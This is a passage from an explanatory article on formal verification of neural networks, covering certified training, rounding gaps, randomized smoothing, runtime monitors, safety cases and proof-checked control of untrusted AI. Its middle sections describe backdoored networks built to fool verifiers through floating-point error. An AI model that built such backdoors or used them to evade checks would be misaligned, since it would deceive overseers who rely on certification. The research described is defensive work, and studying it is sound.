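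Memory is also an obstacle, because standard verifiers have to keep a network's weights and all the coefficients of its straight-line bounds on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques from the training of large models to spread this work over several GPUs. This should help with larger networks, but it doesn't tighten the bounds. The largest open language models have thousands of times as many weights as GPT-2, and someone would still have to specify what to prove about them.

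### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Certified training calculates bounds on the outputs for all inputs within ε of each training example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error those bounds allow, not just the error on the example itself. The resulting network is more robust, and its bounds stay tight enough for a verifier to prove its robustness.

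This kind of training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report figures for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained with a recent method of this kind. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

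| Photographs and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

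Networks trained only for accuracy have long labelled more than 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. But a developer who wants proofs for an ε of 8/255, about 3% of the full range of brightness, has to settle for a network that gets more than 40% of photographs wrong, an error rate few people would accept in a car. An ε of 2/255 reduces accuracy much less but protects against much smaller changes.

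Some of the gap between the two kinds of accuracy may come from the verifier. For an ε of 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier also ran out of time on more than twice as many photographs. If both networks were robust on every photograph that timed out, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. It is therefore not yet known which network is more robust. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each photograph, and the timeouts alone added up to 35 days.

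Certified training makes a network measurably worse at its task, a problem that seldom arises when hand-written software is made easier to verify. The developers of seL4, for example, simplified parts of their kernel to make it easier to prove correct, and it still did its job. The loss in performance matters less for simple tasks, such as the advice for aircraft, than for recognising things in photographs.

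### What a proof of robustness means

Local robustness means that the label doesn't change within a certain distance of a given input, but the label may still be wrong. A network that labels every photograph "no pedestrian" is locally robust around every photograph, at any distance, and a verifier could prove this almost instantly. Local robustness is an incomplete specification, like the one that allowed `maximum` to always return its first input.

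Certified accuracy partly solves this problem by counting only photographs that the network labels correctly. The person who labelled the photograph provides the evidence that the label is right, and the proof shows that the network gives nearby images the same label. This makes sense only if those images deserve that label. With colour values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.5, the neighbours of every photograph include a plain grey rectangle. A network that correctly labelled both a pedestrian and an empty street, and was robust at that distance around both, would have to give the grey rectangle two different labels. That is impossible, so a larger ε isn't always better.

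A proof about one photograph also does not cover the next one that a camera takes. The 66.0% figure comes from 10,000 test photographs. It is good statistical evidence that a verifier could certify about two-thirds of similar photographs, but it has all the usual limits of testing. A developer could run the verifier on each new photograph. That might prove that the network's label is stable, but nobody would have checked whether the label was right.

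The sentence filters in the competition show how a set of inputs can be both too large and too small. Their developers took sentences such as questions to a medical chatbot, generated variations with the same meaning, and turned each one into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then had to prove that every point in the smallest box around those lists got the same label. A new rewording might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

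Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, make a similar complaint about photographs. If ε is large enough for the neighbours of a daytime image to include the same road at night, they also include images that no camera could produce. The researchers therefore looked for a set of inputs that was closer to what a car might meet. In a driving simulator, they produced two images from exactly the same position, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or with the sun low in the sky. They then considered every blend of the two:

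x(s) = clear + s × (disturbed − clear), with s between 0 and 1

Thousands of pixels now depend on the single number s, which makes verification much easier. The researchers calculated how far these disturbances could shift the steering of four small networks, the largest with about 102,000 units. On one road, the calculation covered 133 positions and took minutes on one GPU. They compare this with the 10¹³³ combinations that a tester would face with ten strengths of disturbance at each position. That comparison overstates the advantage of verification, because the networks treat each image separately, so 1,330 test images would cover the same ten strengths at every position. But those tests would still miss the strengths in between. In one case, a network that would have passed a test on the original images alone steered worst at an intermediate strength.

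This property is more meaningful than robustness to arbitrary changes in pixels, but how meaningful it is depends on whether the blends look like anything the camera would see. An image halfway between day and night may not look like dusk. The researchers had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, which blends of two fixed images can't represent.

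## Does a proof about a network hold for the network that actually runs?

Most neural network verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the computers that run networks round almost every result. A network running in a car, for example, can therefore give different answers from the one a verifier proved robust, even if both have the same weights.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps about 16. Between roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ and 18 × 10¹⁵ it can represent only even whole numbers, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the steps:

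- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0
- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Rounding can make a correct theorem about a network false for the program that runs it. The small network in the previous section computes y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, y is positive whenever x₂ is, because y equals either 2x₂ or x₁ + x₂. But if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 10⁻¹⁷, a double-precision program rounds both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to 1 and returns 0 for y.

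Most networks use 32-bit numbers, which keep only about seven digits, and some chips use 16 or 8 bits. A unit may add up thousands of products in an order that depends on the software and the chip. ONNX, the file format in which the annual competition distributes its networks, doesn't necessarily fix that order, so two machines can load the same file and compute slightly different outputs.

### Photographs at the edge of a proof

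Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these small differences can break a verifier's claims. They trained two small networks, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their verifier, MIPVerify, is "complete", meaning that given enough time it should always find either a proof or a counterexample. For each network, they chose 32 images around which MIPVerify claimed local robustness, and attacked each one in three steps:

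1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify only just claimed robustness. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would have made the claim fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the neighbouring image on which the correct label had the smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that neighbour's colour values, without leaving the verified region, and kept the changes that reduced the lead.

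The attack succeeded if the running network gave the neighbour a different label. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has several ways to compute the same layer, and Jia and Rinard tried five of them. The table shows how many of the 32 attacks succeeded with each one.

| How PyTorch computed the layers | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
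| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attacks, 82 succeeded, including 18 that succeeded without the random changes. The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, failed most often.

A claim of local robustness covers every image in the region, so these 82 images contradict MIPVerify's results. The figures don't show how often ordinary photographs would do so, because every image was deliberately darkened to the edge of what MIPVerify would accept.

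CROWN, a less precise verifier that encloses each bend between straight lines, did better. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the darkened ones. Because its bounds are loose, it can usually prove a property only when the property holds with some margin, and here that margin was larger than the rounding errors.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Loose bounds don't protect against someone who designs the network to exploit rounding error. Jia and Rinard built a network in which CROWN proves that a certain unit always outputs zero. The network compares this output with 0.0000001, so a rounding error slightly larger than that changes the label. They found inputs that triggered this change for all five ways of computing the layers.

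Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used the trick with 10¹⁶ against MIPVerify. One unit in their network adds a huge number, its negative and 1. The running network adds the 1 last, after the huge numbers cancel, and gets 1. The solvers MIPVerify relies on evidently lost the 1 to rounding, so MIPVerify concluded that the unit was always off. The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and MIPVerify was wrong every time.

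An inspector would notice a weight of 10¹⁶, so another version of the network replaces it with smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, weights of about 2.1 are enough, since 2.1⁵⁰ is more than 10¹⁶. This version fooled MIPVerify almost as reliably.

They then used the unit as a switch for a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so it reads a 3 as a 4. That pixel is black in every image in the collection, so the network's accuracy on the test images stayed at 98.11%. The researchers set ε to 0.1, which lets the pixel become bright enough to trigger the backdoor, so a correct verifier would have rejected every image. MIPVerify rejected 4.38%, the same share as without the backdoor.

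In this attack, the running network computes the mathematically correct sum and the verifier gets it wrong. A verifier with exact arithmetic would find this backdoor, but an attacker can instead build one that opens only when the unit outputs 0. In exact arithmetic the unit always outputs 1, so a sound verifier for exact arithmetic may correctly certify that network. On a machine that computes (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ in that order, the unit outputs 0 and the backdoor opens. If the developers' own machines add in a different order, their tests will miss it too. Soundness for exact arithmetic gives no protection here, because the theorem doesn't cover the rounding in the deployed network.

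Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence against their own attack: change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This barely affects ordinary trained networks, but it stops the attack's two huge weights from cancelling and leaves a remainder far larger than 1 in magnitude. About half the time the remainder is negative and the backdoor never activates. Otherwise it is positive and too large for rounding to hide. In one such case, MIPVerify detected the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

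### Verifying the code itself

One can verify the C program that runs a network, including its rounding, instead of a mathematical version of the network. Verifiers for ordinary C programs already reason about floating-point numbers. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these verifiers on 912 problems, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights.

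Some networks use the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), in their units. Its value should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, they answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC got the most right, 371, but also got 121 wrong. ESBMC got 162 right and none wrong. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste time but don't create unjustified trust. However, PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe.

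The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but less than 10% in every group of problems about whole networks. In the two groups from the neural network competition, the rates were 3% and zero. In another group, ESBMC could not prove any network safe if its layers were more than four units wide. The specialised verifiers in the competition can handle some networks with millions of weights, but most of them avoid this harder problem by assuming exact arithmetic.

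Some of the networks had only one input, so Manino and colleagues could find the right answers by running every 32-bit value in the range. ESBMC solved 6 of those 96 problems. Exhaustive testing worked better here and also accounted for rounding, but a second 32-bit input would have made it infeasible.

The same study gives some evidence of how often rounding matters in networks not designed as attacks. Verifiers had found counterexamples to 208 properties of networks from the competition. When the researchers ran these inputs through the C versions, they reproduced violations of all but two properties. This is reassuring, but because it tests only the counterexamples, it doesn't show how many of the proofs would hold for the C versions.

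### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers are also complicated programs with ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate had 955, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

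A low count of bad answers is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they reject a claimed proof only if another verifier produces a valid counterexample. A false proof goes unnoticed if no other verifier finds one. SobolBox, for example, had only two bad answers, although its developer acknowledges that its "proved" verdicts are unsound because they rely on samples.

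Rounding makes it hard to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions between verifiers allowed an input to miss the stated limits slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the result couldn't refute another verifier's proof. The organisers acknowledge that the closest cases still depend on how their program rounds.

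*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a more direct way to catch false proofs. It uses networks trained to give wrong answers on 206 chosen inputs and correct answers on most others, so that the usual searches for counterexamples would miss the planted ones. These networks exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a set of such problems for the 2025 competition. Every property in the set was false, so a claimed proof probably meant that the verifier had a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues explain.

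Planted errors can reveal that a verifier is faulty, but a particular proof can be confirmed only if the verifier produces a certificate that a simpler program can check. For the small network, the certificate could be the previous section's proof that y is never negative, which treats x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases.

A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the arithmetic in each is right. It doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases, just as a proof kernel can check a proof without relying on the tactics that built it. For hard problems, the list of cases may be enormous. Davis and colleagues report that researchers have used the reasoning system Imandra to build a certified checker for Marabou's certificates. The competition's organisers describe requiring certificates as a long-term goal. A certificate about exact arithmetic also doesn't cover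 rounding in the deployed network.

In November 2026, Davis and colleagues instead proved properties of a verifier, VeRAPAk. It divides a set of inputs into boxes, uses other programs to check each box, and subdivides any box they can't settle. If it lost a box that contained a counterexample, it could wrongly certify the network. The researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the pieces of a divided box cover all of it without overlapping, and that the dividing eventually stops.

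The proof for VeRAPAk covers only the part that divides the inputs into boxes, so users must still trust the programs that decide the result for each box. The guarantee that VeRAPAk stops is also weak in practice, because it relies only on the fact that a box can't be narrower than the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, 2⁻¹⁴⁹. A single input range of width 1 could be halved 149 times before reaching that limit, giving 2¹⁴⁹ pieces.

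This proof also does not account for rounding, because it describes a model with exact numbers, while VeRAPAk is a Python program that uses floating-point numbers. The researchers therefore tested the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violations. Their tests tolerated relative errors of one part in 10,000 to avoid false alarms from rounding, so a sliver of that size could be missing between two boxes without failing a test. The random changes in Jia and Rinard's attack were hundreds of times smaller than that.

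### How much the gap matters

Rounding is probably a minor problem for developers who train a network honestly and want to know whether it is robust. Jia and Rinard had to push images to the edge of the verified region, and all but two of the 208 properties with counterexamples still failed in C. These developers have more reason to worry about whether the region contains the images a camera will take. Rounding is a more serious problem for a regulator who certifies networks from outside companies, because a supplier could design a network so that a tiny rounding error changes its output.

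The simplest precaution is a safety margin, such as proving robustness for an ε of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. This would probably stop many attacks at the edge of the region. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin does not guarantee robustness, because the right size depends on the network and an attacker can magnify the rounding errors. A larger margin also means that fewer images qualify as robust.

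A verifier can instead account for rounding by rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, and by allowing for rounding errors in the network's own computation. PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition, and its developers say it is sound for floating-point numbers when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't say this of its faster GPU mode. The analysis also has to match how the network is computed, so switching to the Winograd method or a less precise chip can invalidate the result.

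Another option is to restrict the network's numbers so that rounding errors can't build up. If every weight and every unit's output is a multiple of 1/16, then every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the error in a computed sum stays below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition. The verifier and the running network then agree. However, this restriction makes the network coarser, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers knew much less about training and verifying robust networks of this kind.

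The developers of seL4 closed a similar gap with translation validation, which proves that the compiled machine code means the same as the C code. For a network, the equivalent would be a proof that the deployed program computes the verified function, or stays within a stated error of it. The floating-point standard already defines the result of each basic operation, onnx2c turns a network into C with a definite order of operations, and a verified compiler such as CompCert could translate that C. A proof connecting the C program to the mathematical network is still missing, and the software verifiers that might supply it fail on most whole networks. This approach also suits small networks on simple chips much better than large ones on GPUs. GPUs do many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary, so a proof would have to hold for every order the hardware might use.

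## How are proof, sampling and runtime checks combined for learned components?

Neural network verifiers scale poorly to large networks and usually don't account for rounding. Developers can avoid both problems by proving a theorem about random noise and sampling the network's responses to that noise.

### Voting on noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed how to turn any image classifier into a new one that decides by vote. Their method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to every colour value. It then runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a photograph in four steps:

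1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the label's probability. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability is at least p.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify the label for every image within a distance R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p) of the photograph. Otherwise, abstain.

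Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies below. It is 0 when p is 0.5, 1 when p is about 0.84, and 2 when p is about 0.977. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values.

If p in the formula is 0.84, then 84% of the cloud of noisy copies around the photograph gets the label "pedestrian". An attacker who alters the photograph moves the whole cloud. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst case is when the other 16% all lies beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. That boundary is σ from the centre, because 84% of a normal distribution lies below one standard deviation above the mean. Until the attacker has moved the cloud by σ, more than half of it is still on the "pedestrian" side, so the vote doesn't change.

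If the label's true probability were p, all 100,000 copies would get that label with probability p¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting this probability to 0.001 gives p ≈ 0.99993 and R ≈ 3.8σ when all the copies do get the same label. The rule of three uses the same reasoning at a lower confidence level. R grows slowly with more samples, and certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same label.

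R follows from p by a theorem that assumes nothing about the network's size or design, but the value of p comes from sampling. The certificate is therefore statistical and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a developer who certifies 10,000 photographs should allow for about ten wrong certificates.

Sampling is better justified here than in a road test. The trials must be independent and come from the right distribution, and the developer ensures both by generating the noise. Rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate the result, provided that the samples come from the same program and machine that will run in use. A small gap remains because a computer's random numbers only approximate a normal distribution.

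The certificate covers the vote and not the original network, so the deployed system has to run the vote too. With 100 copies, the vote took 0.15 seconds per photograph and abstained 12% of the time, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. At a distance of 0.5, their classifier was correct and certified for 49% of photographs. This is a small distance, since changing all 150,528 colour values in a photograph by an imperceptible 1/255 gives a distance of 1.5. More noise allows certification at larger distances but makes the photographs harder to recognise, and at a distance of 3 the figure fell to 12%.

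Later researchers raised the 49% by removing the noise before classifying. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put an existing diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an existing classifier. They certified 71% at the same distance without retraining either. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) also trained the classifier on cases where the diffusion model misjudged the noise badly. They reported 74%, but on only 100 photographs, too few to distinguish the result from 71%.

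Computing time is the other obstacle. Certifying one ImageNet photograph originally took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean photograph. It measures how far this network overestimates the winning share on other photographs, and subtracts a margin to allow for the error. One run of the second network replaces up to 10,000 runs of the first, and certified accuracy changes by at most 0.84 percentage points. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) cuts the work per photograph from 2,000 runs to 51. At a distance of 0.14, its method certified 56% of photographs, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing.

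Both shortcuts bring back an assumption that smoothing avoided, because their guarantees hold only on average, over photographs like those used for calibration. Zargarbashi and colleagues allow up to 5% of inputs, on average, to be approved after an attack has changed the label. They acknowledge that this bound guarantees nothing about any particular input or group of inputs, so the errors could all be photographs of pedestrians at night. The guarantee from Park and colleagues also requires the photograph being checked to come from the calibration distribution, which rules out photographs an attacker has altered. Zargarbashi and colleagues require this only of the original photograph, before the attack.

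### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Smoothing treats the network as a black box. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used knowledge of how particular networks work to shorten proofs about them. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could run each network on all of them. This established an average accuracy of 99.92% and took roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network.

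They then worked out what the weights do. Each network takes a weighted average of its four inputs. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates and the network copies it to the output. This suggests a shorter proof. A mix of several smaller numbers can't distort the output more than repeated copies of whichever one distorts it most, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which has a special role in the network) and one other. This proof took about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than the earlier one, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%.

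Still shorter proofs, of about 2 million operations, replace parts of the network with simple approximations, each with a small error. The best of the main ones guaranteed only 70% accuracy, and some guaranteed 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues didn't know how the errors in different parts combine, so they had to assume the worst combination, which can be orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

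These proofs cover every possible input, unlike proofs of local robustness, but they need a task with a known right answer. They can also show whether an explanation of a network is complete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, but neither explanation led to a useful bound on accuracy. The paper's own explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

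Researchers had to construct each of these proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this work with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity in many layers of a model into separate features. In tests on small language models, including one with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers. For a whole model, the errors were too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

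### Steering through fog that nobody drove in

Engineers can learn little about safety from a bound on a network's output until they relate it to the behavior of the machine the network controls. Ghalan and colleagues blended clear and disturbed camera images to verify small steering networks, and also tried to predict whether a simulated car would stay in its lane.

They trained two networks for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter bends. One network in each pair learned only from clear weather, and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun. The car travelled at a constant 20 miles an hour and could drift 2.19 feet before leaving its lane. A simple model of how cars turn converts that distance into a limit on steering error, given how long an error lasts before the car corrects it. They set this duration to 1.85 seconds based on the highway drives and used the same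 value on the arterial road. They certified a network if its average steering error over the whole road stayed within the limit, however strong the disturbance was at each position.

| Road | Training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
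| Arterial | Clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial | All conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The calculation matched the drives in ten of the 12 cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the network failed certification. The calculation let the disturbance vary in strength from one position to the next, and the researchers found patterns of variation that exceeded the limit by about a fifth. No simulated drive included such variation.

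Two of the matches are less convincing than they look. The arterial network trained only in clear weather left its lane in full fog and in full low sun, but the calculated error in those conditions was only 69% and 37% of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the lane departures to the error at intermediate strengths, the only ones where it exceeded the limit. The calculation may therefore have rejected the network for the wrong reason. The researchers left drives at intermediate strengths for later work.

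A certificate here also doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane, because it limits only an average over the road, and a long drift to the left could cancel out one to the right. The theorem covers only the network's outputs for blended images at the recorded positions. The rest of the argument depends on the turning model and the 1.85 seconds. The researchers describe their result as one part of a safety case, not a substitute for one.

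### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and limit what it can do. In runtime assurance, a small, trusted monitor checks each of the learned controller's commands before it reaches the machine. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes this as separating safety from the controller's other objectives. The monitor passes safe commands through unchanged. If a command is unsafe, some designs switch to a backup controller, which is called the Simplex approach. Others change the command only as much as safety requires, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains.

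Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, it can't wait until 40 metres remain, because the learned controller might accelerate before the next check. If the car accelerated at 3 metres per second squared, it would cover another 2 metres before that check and then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake as soon as the distance falls below 43.2 metres.

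Engineers have to prove three things about such a system:

- Whatever the learned controller does before the next check, the backup will still be able to keep the car safe.
- Once the backup takes over, it does keep the car safe.
- The monitor's code carries out the check correctly and on time.

None of these proofs involves the network's weights. The backup can also be much less capable than the network, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difference fundamental to Simplex. A backup that can only brake is enough for this car, but an aircraft needs one that can keep flying.

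The proofs can still rest on false assumptions. On ice, the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop. The monitor also needs an accurate distance to the obstacle. If a camera network estimates 60 metres when the true distance is 35, even a verified monitor will let the car continue. Engineers who knew that the error never exceeded 5 metres could set the monitor to brake at 48.2 metres instead, but for a learned system, the evidence for such a limit is usually a finite set of measurements, which can't rule out a larger error.

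*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports tests of controllers in 54 simulated driving scenarios. The controllers were safe in all 54 when given perfect information about the surroundings, but in only nine when they relied on learned perception. In the other 45, the car did something unsafe, such as hitting the vehicle in front or leaving its lane. The researchers then added a runtime correction that uses earlier data to estimate which true situations might correspond to each perceived one. This raised the number of safe scenarios to 42. A theorem guaranteed safety if the estimates always included the true situation, but they didn't in the remaining 12 scenarios.

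A monitor that intervenes too often also creates risk, because sudden braking on a highway can cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore scores a perception monitor on both missed errors and false alarms. At ten checks a second, even one false alarm in a million checks would interrupt a car about once every 28 hours of driving.

### What certification rules accept

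Aviation has detailed rules on when a proof can replace a test. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace requirements to the code and to measure how thoroughly their tests exercise it. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers use formal analysis instead of some reviews and tests. They must show that the method is sound and justify its assumptions, and they still have to run tests on the target hardware.

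These rules don't fit neural networks well. A few tests can run every line of the code that does a network's arithmetic while revealing little about its weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. To address this, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed an approach called learning assurance. Its guidance of March 2024 asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and check that the trained model still performs properly once installed. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

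The US Federal Aviation Administration's July 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in use, and it recommends starting with low-risk applications. It sets out principles and plans but does not give a complete procedure for getting a network approved.

Guidance varies across other industries. Fink and colleagues cite three recent documents that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, and the more general ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469. By contrast, IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants, doesn't cover neural networks.

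The newer documents also describe how to get from a requirement to a specification. A safety engineer first identifies what must not happen, such as a temperature above 60°C. A control engineer turns this into precise limits, and a formal-methods expert writes them in a form a verifier can use. According to Fink and colleagues, the three often misunderstand one another, so they may have to repeat the process several times.

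### Safety cases and shared mistakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence of several kinds, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of one for a car with a learned steering network might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Steering errors stay small in fog of any density | Proof about the network | Simulated fog resembles real fog |
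| The car stays in its lane in fog | Simulated drives | Simulated fog resembles real fog |
| If the car drifts, a backup stops it safely | Proof about the monitor | The camera can locate the lane in fog |
| Crashes are rare | Road tests | Future conditions resemble the tests |

Writing out the assumptions shows that the first two pieces of evidence, despite using different methods, could both be worthless if the simulator gets fog wrong. In the steering study, the verifier's images and the test drives came from the same simulator, so their agreement doesn't show that either result holds in real fog. Ghalan and colleagues first tried to produce fog with a standard formula. The images matched the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog. Real fog could differ from the simulator's in the same way.

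A monitor is also less useful if it tends to fail in the same conditions as the controller it checks. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous mistake goes undetected once in a million hours. But if a tenth of the controller's mistakes happen in fog that also stops the monitor from detecting them, one goes undetected about every 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Knight and Leveson found that programs written by separate people also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

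*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that a separate safeguard is important for controllers that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, because the planner and the model may share an error. It also argues that a formal guarantee about a simplified model, a guarantee for limited disturbances and a successful hardware test shouldn't all carry the same "safe" label.

Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the monitor a different sensor, such as radar, though radar has weaknesses too. They can also look for evidence that would expose a false assumption, rather than more evidence that relies on it. A few drives in real fog could show that the simulator's fog is unrealistic, which no number of simulated drives and no tighter proof about simulated images could do. So few drives would, however, reveal almost nothing about how often the car crashes.

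## Could a general-purpose AI model be proved safe?

A steering network has one job, and engineers can state what counts as failure, such as leaving the lane. Failure is harder to define for a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot or a coding agent. People ask it for medical advice, software repairs and wedding speeches, and it may also run programs or spend money on their behalf. Several researchers have nevertheless argued since 2023 that such systems need mathematical guarantees of safety, because testing will never be enough. Most of their proposals would prove something about the model's outputs, or about the machines that act on them, rather than about its weights.

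### A proof before every action

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the result of the check doesn't depend on who found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed using this to control AI that nobody trusts. The AI would have to supply a proof that its program or plan obeys a safety rule, and a simple, trusted machine would check the proof before allowing the program to run or the plan to be carried out.

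Tegmark and Omohundro built on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it follows a stated rule, and the computer runs it only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware. GPUs would run only programs with proofs, drones would not take off without one, and DNA synthesisers would make only sequences proved safe. They would apply this first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to GPUs and the factories that make them.

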